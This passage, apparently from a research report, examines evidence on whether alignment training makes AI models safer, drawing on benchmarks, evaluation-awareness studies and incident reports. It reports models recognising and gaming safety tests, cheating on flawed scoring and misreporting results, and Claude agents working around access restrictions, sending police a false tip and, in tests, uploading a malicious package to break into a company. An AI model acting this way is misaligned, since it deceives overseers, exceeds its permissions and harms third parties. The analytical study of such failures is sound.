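The 55.8% figure measures how often components matched the list of deceptive designs, and some matches are much more serious than others. About a fifth of the instances were colours chosen to provoke an emotion, such as a red button meant to create urgency, which many shoppers would hardly notice. A membership page that offers only to pause the membership is much worse. Some faults might also disappear on a complete website, where a privacy notice could appear elsewhere on the page. But the components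 had no JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, so the audit could have missed tricks that use movement or delay. No shoppers took part, so the study did not measure lost money, privacy or time.

The models' explanations helped the annotators find problems that the screen alone did not reveal, such as a sign-up box that interrupts shopping and cannot be closed. But a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice, and its stated reason for choosing a colour can make a harmless button look manipulative.

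The audit also provides some evidence on human review. Even with a published list, the annotators disagreed a lot at first, and they needed a detailed handbook and several rounds of discussion to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. A programmer who glances at a generated page before publishing it will probably catch much less. Missing information is especially easy to overlook, and more than half of the sign-up and account-creation components that collected personal details did not explain how the shop would use them.

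Developers also cannot rely on a model to remove deceptive designs afterwards. Chen, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment that tested whether GPT-4o could make existing web pages less manipulative. It removed code linked to possible deceptive designs in 45% of cases, and sometimes added new ones.

### Why the audit can't isolate the effect of alignment

The audit can't show whether alignment made interfaces more or less deceptive, because Chen, Shen and colleagues tested only finished products and had no rate from before alignment to compare with. With no stated goal, the finished models produced deceptive designs 52.5% of the time. If the same models' rate before alignment was 80%, the training prevented many deceptive designs, but if it was 30%, the training increased them.

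Differences between the finished models can't be attributed to alignment alone. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower rate of deceptive designs than Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.3% against 60.7%), but the two models also differ in their original training data, size and design. Chen, Shen and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier survey of 11,000 shopping websites. Social pressure and false urgency made up 91% of the deceptive designs in that survey but 14% of those in the generated components, where visual steering was far more common. These figures are shares of the deceptive designs found, so they can't show whether people or models produce such designs more often.

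A fair baseline is also hard to find. A raw language model may continue the request as if it were a web page instead of writing the component, and its output may then seem harmless only because it doesn't work well enough to deceive users. A useful comparison would therefore include a model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences, and would count usable components separately from harmless ones.

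The audit does give strong evidence against the simpler assumption that a model with modern alignment training will avoid deceptive designs in response to ordinary requests. It also reveals a problem with whose preferences the training follows. A developer or shop owner asks for the code, but the design steers shoppers, who never see the prompt. A model that follows its user's instructions faithfully may therefore help the shop in ways that harm shoppers. If raters judge such code only as customers of the AI company, their preferences will not reflect that harm.

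### Barriers for disabled users

An interface can also exclude people unintentionally. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) reviews earlier research that found barriers for disabled users in interface code from language models, even when the prompt asks for accessible code. It also cites the 2026 WebAIM Million, an accessibility survey of popular websites, which names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to that year's decline in accessibility. Like the audit of shops, this evidence is limited because it concerns finished models. The survey's explanation is also a judgment about a trend rather than a comparison of matched sites.

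Repairing the barriers afterwards only partly works. In one small test described in the paper, ChatGPT fixed 37 of 39 accessibility faults on two websites. Across 88 sites, only about 70% of the faults could be fixed, and colour contrast was persistently difficult. The paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier study of such repairs had reported whether the changes also did harm.

Training could address accessibility directly, because programs can easily check part of it. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes A11YN, a 2025 system by Yoon and colleagues that rewards a model for writing code that follows the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. But automatic tools check only some of the guidelines. For example, they can detect whether an error message exists, but not whether it explains the error.

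How a reward combines accessibility with quality also matters. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a reward for generated interfaces that at first gave high scores to plausible screens even when their controls did not work properly. The researchers revised the scoring so that serious faults could override the quality score, and multiplied the result by an accessibility factor. A beautiful screen with serious accessibility faults then loses most of its reward, whereas its looks could make up for those faults if the scores were simply added.

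## What safety benchmarks measure across models

The audit of generated shops could not separate the effect of alignment from the other differences between the models. Safety benchmarks have the same problem when people use them to compare finished models. A training experiment can compare two versions of one model, but a newer finished model usually has more parameters, different training data and more alignment training than an older one, and it often comes from a different company.

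Differences in capability are the biggest problem when comparing safety scores across models. Suppose scores on a safety benchmark have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.6 with the amount of alignment training. If capability is the only link between alignment training and safety scores, the two will still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A chart of these models would make alignment training appear to improve safety, even though it had no effect on the scores.

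Comparisons across models are still useful because outside researchers can test a commercial model but can't retrain it with one step left out. By comparing enough models, researchers can also learn what a benchmark tracks, which they can't learn from an experiment on one model.

### A score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used such a collection to check the benchmarks themselves. Their title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They measured how easily each benchmark lends itself to this, in four steps:

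1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance 1.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model.
4. They ranked the models by this sum and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

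The capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is its rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, so a model that was good at one task was usually good at the others. It was not simply a measure of size. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 1.10, while Falcon with 40 billion scored 0.54.

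Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
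|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Pleasing a model that stands in for human judges | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing no preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.285 |
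| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.875 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely with model capability. The correlations with computing power used in training were mostly similar, so a developer could raise many of these scores just by training a bigger model for longer.

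Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two standard tests of alignment with human preferences, mainly tracked capability. Some of the best base models, which have had no chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A high rank on either test is therefore good evidence that people like a model's answers, but poor evidence that its alignment training made it safer.

Sycophancy got worse as capability rose, and the trend was almost as strong in base models (−0.656), so raters who reward agreement can't be the whole cause. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

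A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text leaves the answer unclear and a second, easier set where the text supplies it. As models became more capable, scores on the first set fell slightly (a correlation of −0.373), while scores on the second rose strongly (0.768) because answering those questions mostly requires reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second set as a measure of safety.

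### How a formula can mix safety with accuracy

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration bears on trustworthiness because users need to know when to double-check. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. In the simple case where each answer is right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

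$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose a calibrated model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.09, so it gets a better score, 0.10, even though users can't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

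Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the square root of the calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the second measure. They also found that this error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so chat training may make a model's confidence less reliable. But this was not a controlled experiment, because the two groups did not match exactly.

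### When capability does reduce harm

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something that keeps people safe. A model that reliably gives the right dose of a child's fever medicine does less harm than one that often gets it wrong, and the child benefits equally whether that accuracy came from alignment or from a larger training run.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. But they argue that if a safety score would have risen anyway as models grew, the rise is not evidence that an alignment method worked, and that safety researchers would do better to work on problems that growth leaves unsolved. Safetywashing therefore weakens the claim that alignment caused the improvement more than the claim that models handle ordinary requests more safely. Newer models may well do less harm on ordinary requests, partly because they know more.

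More knowledge also makes some harms easier, so the strong negative result for WMDP matters. But WMDP measures what a model knows, and a model may know how to make a weapon yet refuse to explain it. The result is evidence of greater potential for misuse, not of more misuse. Weighing the accidents avoided against the misuse made possible would require data on real harm, which no benchmark in the study contains.

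The correlations also do not rule out an effect of alignment. A correlation of about 0.81 means that roughly a third of the variation in TruthfulQA rankings does not follow the capability ranking. Some of that may come from differences in alignment training, and some is noise. The models in the study also varied widely in ability, which tends to make correlations with capability larger. Among leading models of similar ability, differences in scores on the same benchmark might reflect something other than capability. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

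### Whether there is a single alignment score

Before starting the training experiments in OpenAI's 2026 paper on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how a range of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, had done on a large set of alignment evaluations. The evaluations covered subjects including reward hacking, scheming, factuality and sycophancy. If alignment were one property, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on the others.

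The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the results to see what chance alone would produce, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the link is real but weak. If scores follow a bell curve, this correlation means that the better of two models on one test also does better on another about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same calculation gives about 74% for the capability benchmarks in the study by Ren and colleagues.

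Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the evaluations. The strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variance. In shuffled data, the strongest factor still explained between 15.3% and 20.8%, because with a limited number of models some weighted sum will always seem to explain a good deal. The common factor therefore explains about 10 percentage points more of the variance than chance would.

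What would this mean for an overall alignment score, made by averaging many tests? If each pair of tests has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ tests correlates with any one of them at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With 50 tests and $\rho = 0.107$, the correlation between a typical test and the overall score is 0.35, so the overall score explains only about 12% of the differences between models on that test. Yet the overall score would look dependable, because the same assumptions imply that averages from two separate sets of 50 such tests would correlate at about 0.86. A developer could therefore produce a stable ranking of models that is of little use for predicting the behaviour a customer is worried about, such as deception. Real evaluations are less uniform than this, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found groups of tests that correlated more strongly with each other.

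These figures make it hard to interpret OpenAI's claim, repeated in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, that GPT-6 Astra is the most intelligent and aligned model in the world. The capability benchmarks agree enough to give "most intelligent" a fairly clear meaning, but "most aligned" depends much more on which tests a developer includes and how it weights them.

The two studies fit together only in part. Ren and colleagues found that some safety scores rise with capability while others fall, which could make the average correlation between tests very small. Suppose half of the tests had a correlation of 0.8 with capability and the other half −0.8, and the tests had nothing else in common. Pairs from the same half would correlate at 0.64 and mixed pairs at −0.64, so the average would be close to zero. But a single factor, capability, would then explain about 64% of the variance. OpenAI's figure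 of 28.2% is far below that. Most of the variation between its models must come from things specific to one test or a few tests, or from noise. (OpenAI's models also have more in common than the ones in the 2024 study, and when models differ less, noise takes up more of the variation.)

Jagadeesh and colleagues treat the common factor as evidence for their hypothesis that models have broad behavioural tendencies. Capability could also produce a common factor, since GPT-5.5 is more capable than o3 and had later alignment work. Their test of beneficial traits has the same ambiguity. Scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although corrigibility and openness about the model's own thinking remained weak. The test correlated more closely with a factuality test than with any other evaluation, at 0.85, and factual knowledge is a large part of capability. Its 0.84 correlation with DeceptionBench,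 a test of deception, is harder to explain by knowledge alone. Their controlled trait-training experiment is better evidence for broad tendencies.

### Whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. TruthfulQA is a good example of why this matters, because its name suggests a broad measure of truthfulness and researchers often use it to study truthfulness and even deception.

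A model can fail a TruthfulQA question because it learned a misconception from its training text, or because it gives the popular answer despite containing the correct information, for instance to please the user. TruthfulQA marks both answers wrong, although only the second is dishonest. If a developer trains a larger model with more knowledge, failures from ignorance become rarer and the score rises, whether or not the model has become more honest.

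The correlations suggest that knowledge accounts for most of the differences between models. TruthfulQA scores also tracked capability in base models, with a correlation of 0.697. Ren and colleagues had considered that they might not, because base models might repeat the errors in their training text. More capable models were better at identifying which common beliefs were false, but they were also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to repeat a user's preferred answer. A buyer who chose a model by its TruthfulQA score could therefore easily end up with a sycophantic one.

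Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names. When TruthfulQA is the measure, "truthfulness" and "accuracy" are nearly two names for the same thing.

The same test can be valid for one comparison and misleading for another. Li and colleagues compared the same models before and after preference training, so differences in model size or original training data could not explain the drop they found in TruthfulQA scores, as they could explain a gap between two companies' models. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have often proposed holding the model constant as a rule, but that later work tends to abandon the rule once a benchmark becomes popular. They would prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability.

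Most developers check the validity of their internal tests themselves. One exception is OpenAI, where staff from the research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well the company's evaluations measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's November 2026 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### When a model recognises the test

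A well-designed test can still mislead if the model recognises it and acts differently. The easiest way to measure this evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes research by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, scored 60% on evaluation awareness.

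A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic examines its internal activity too. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, takes these figures from Anthropic's technical report and objects that the company gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model's choices safer or riskier, or by how much.

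That information is essential for correcting a result. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests, misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it does, and misbehaves at rate $m_0$ otherwise. The measured rate is

$$m_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,m_0 + a\,m_1$$

If the model never believes that real use is a test, the measurement is wrong by $a(m_1 - m_0)$. Researchers have found that awareness of being tested improves behaviour in some cases, which makes the model look safer than it is, and worsens it in others, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

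In one small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave the model a coding task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

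Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how they looked at patterns of activity that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of which related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

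This finding complicates training experiments as well as comparisons between companies, because alignment training may make a model better at spotting tests. In the Fable experiment, the cheating rate was 34% for a model unaware that it was being tested and 7% for an aware one. At those rates, if training raised the share of tests the model recognises from 10% to 50%, measured cheating would fall from 31% to 21% even though cheating in real use stayed at 34%.

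Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It compared their decisions after meeting a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated mistaken beliefs about a test's purpose.

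To test whether those ideas affected behaviour, the researchers varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted their performance substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted it in the other. For instance, an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might continue despite a warning that would otherwise stop it.

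This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2. Besides identifying the task as a test, the added line stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, a strong hint about what the graders were looking for. If this explanation is right, most current measures, which count how often models recognise tests, leave out the more important question of what models infer about each test's purpose.

### What a fixed set of tests misses

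Developers rely on fixed test suites to compare models on the same questions. But a suite can stop measuring what it once did. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool the best models of the time, may once have measured resistance to trickery, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.815. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, whose scores on a fixed collection of confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary accuracy. When an attack instead calculated a new distortion for each picture, the correlation was −0.418.

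Models can also learn to avoid the kinds of traps a benchmark contains. In the benchmark that included the Fable experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated almost 0% of the time on most of the tempting tasks and about 10% on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws. It also misreported the numbers in some of its solutions. The author tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

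Even accurate safety evaluations can miss failures that come with a model's new abilities, because nobody has yet written tests for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

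OpenAI now describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them as one of three methods, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. Some OpenAI researchers have also begun to replay real conversations with a new model before its release, partly because invented test prompts may not resemble those users write.

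## Evidence from systems in use

A test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Real use shows how a model answers the requests people actually make, and only real use shows what happens to those people afterwards. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. She describes a method at OpenAI in which a reasoning model looks for such failures in the way users respond. This should work best for failures that annoy or confuse people, and less well for flattery, which many people enjoy.

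### What incident reports leave out

Much of the public evidence from real use comes from incident reports. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a typical database entry, records that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To test whether alignment makes models safer, we would also need to know how many times such an incident could have happened, and how often it happens with the same system without the alignment training.

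The number of reported incidents is roughly

$$N \times m \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $m$ is the rate of harm per use, and $s$ is the share of harmful cases that somebody notices and reports. Suppose that use triples, better training halves the rate of harm, and closer monitoring doubles the share that comes to light. Reported incidents would then triple, although each use had become half as dangerous.

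Anthropic has published how many transcripts it searched to find its cybersecurity incidents, which is rare. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

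Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to break into anything. Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, which is more than 2,500 times as high and is the better figure for anyone who plans to run such tests. We can't tell from either figure what alignment contributed, because there is no matching rate for a Claude without alignment training.

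### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then began withdrawing it within days because it was too agreeable. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training and why the company's checks failed.

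OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

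The covariance result explains how this can happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of signals $r_i$ with weights $w_i$, its covariance with sycophancy $h$ is a weighted sum too:

$$\text{Cov}(h, R) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{Cov}(h, r_i)$$

As an invented example, suppose the total starts at −0.30, so that training reduces sycophancy, and each of three changes adds 0.12. Any one change alone brings the total to −0.18, so sycophancy still falls, but all three together bring it to +0.06, so sycophancy rises. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the problem.

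OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than harm to ordinary users whom a chatbot flatters into bad decisions.

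The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

This is the clearest public case of a preferred model that was less safe than the one it replaced. ChatGPT had been running the earlier version only days before, so a change in who was using it is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI did not publish how often either version gave sycophantic answers or how many people were harmed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Because both versions had been through alignment training, the case is evidence against the idea that training on what users like makes a model safer, but not against alignment methods in general. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, another part of the same training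 had been limiting the harm.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over a behavioural problem even when user comparisons look good.

### Mental-health conversations before and after an update

A before-and-after measurement favours alignment. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The company wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers in three areas and used them to train the model and track its performance. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

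| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall on hard conversations, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard conversations, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score on hard conversations, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Weekly users whose conversations show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

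The percentages of users are small, but 0.15% of 500 million people is 750,000 a week. If the decreases in the first row are accurate, many vulnerable people got better answers.

The clinicians' ratings are the most independent part of this evidence, although OpenAI drew the clinicians from a network whose members also wrote ideal answers for it. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones, and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. On the automated tests, the share of failing answers fell by 89%, 61% and 94% in the three areas, which is more than the clinicians found. Part of the difference may be that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the earlier GPT-5. But the automated grader also applied the same OpenAI guides used in training, so a model that learned them would score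 better even where clinicians saw less improvement.

The figures for real use are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so a fall of 65% could mean that undesired answers went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Its estimate for self-harm covers the new safeguards and the new model together, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

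Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,090 messages, of which only about 8% would be real cases. A slight change in the detector could shift the reported rates even if users and the model stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially for reasons like this.

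Outside commentary added context but no new measurements. The Decoder, a technology news site, contrasted the update with OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. If that push had encouraged emotional reliance, some of the 80% fall would reflect the repair of damage from earlier product decisions, and the improvement would look less impressive when compared with a less human-like chatbot. No independent replication appears to exist, and outsiders can't repeat the real-use measurement without access to the private conversations. OpenAI measured only what the model wrote and did not track how it affected users.

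User preference would be a poor guide to improvements like these. In a later update, OpenAI gave ChatGPT safety summaries to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

### Claude on real websites

An agent can harm people who have never used it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that the company had not intended:

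- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact".

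The best-documented case happened on July 18. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

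The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was small because the website's filter caught the tip, and the delay shows how easily such an action can be missing from incident counts. Anthropic's list establishes what Claude did on these sites, but it gives only categories, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent does such things.

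Anthropic's instructions for the task banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. Claude did what it was asked without breaking a stated rule, and still gave false information to the police. As with the deceptive shop pages, the people harmed had not written the instructions. A list of banned actions will always have gaps, so an agent's safety depends partly on whether it recognises harms the list doesn't cover.

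Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A plausible cause is training that rewards finishing tasks but penalises breaking restrictions too lightly. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

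A raw text predictor would probably never have sent the tip, because it could not have carried out the task. This fits the argument that alignment makes some harms possible by making a model useful, but one spam-filtered form is weak evidence on whether those harms outweigh the benefits.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents. In those, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to SecurityWeek, 15 third parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

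Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A mistaken belief that nothing was real could therefore excuse much of this behaviour, but not all of it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that the models kept to their exercises, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. These incidents are strong evidence that alignment training can fail when the assigned task is an attack, but weaker evidence about how agents behave in everyday use.

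### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get some of the benefits of real-use evidence before a model reaches anyone. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) set out the method in June, and in December OpenAI listed it among its standard ways of measuring alignment. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details.
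2. It deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write one in its place.
3. Automated graders count undesired behaviour in the new replies, and a separate search looks for new kinds of failure.
4. After the release, OpenAI takes the same measurements on real conversations and checks its forecasts.

With replay, the number of conversations is known and two models can answer the same prompts, neither of which is true of incident reports. Replay also makes tests harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for some traditional benchmarks.

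OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in advance. Across all the releases it studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large. For behaviours whose rate changed a lot, replay predicted both the direction and the size of the change better than OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. Replay would also have exposed the one new kind of misbehaviour found in these releases, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

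The forecasts are good enough to reveal large changes, but a typical error could hide a cut of a third in some harm. Very rare behaviour is beyond the method altogether. If something happens at rate $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replayed conversations is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A million replays have less than a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI says the practical limit of detection is about one in 200,000 messages. Each replay also covers only a single reply, so it may miss harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing emotional reliance. The users in the replayed conversations were also writing to the old model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things.

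Agent tasks are harder to replay, because running them again on live systems could do damage. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the files and past tool responses it needed to be convincing. OpenAI then used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to simulate releasing GPT-5.5 as a coding agent inside the company.

In this testing, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. It outscored older models on OpenAI's test of beneficial traits, so a buyer who saw only those results would have expected steady progress. OpenAI has so far compared one aligned release with the next, which can't show how a model would have behaved without alignment training.

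Outside auditors have to work with poorer data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also describes a study in which OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions still identified the better of two models more often than chance, so outsiders can use the collection for a rough check on a developer's claims.

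### Outside assessment from within

Most of the evidence in this section comes from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold the data on real use. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected the data and shared only aggregates.

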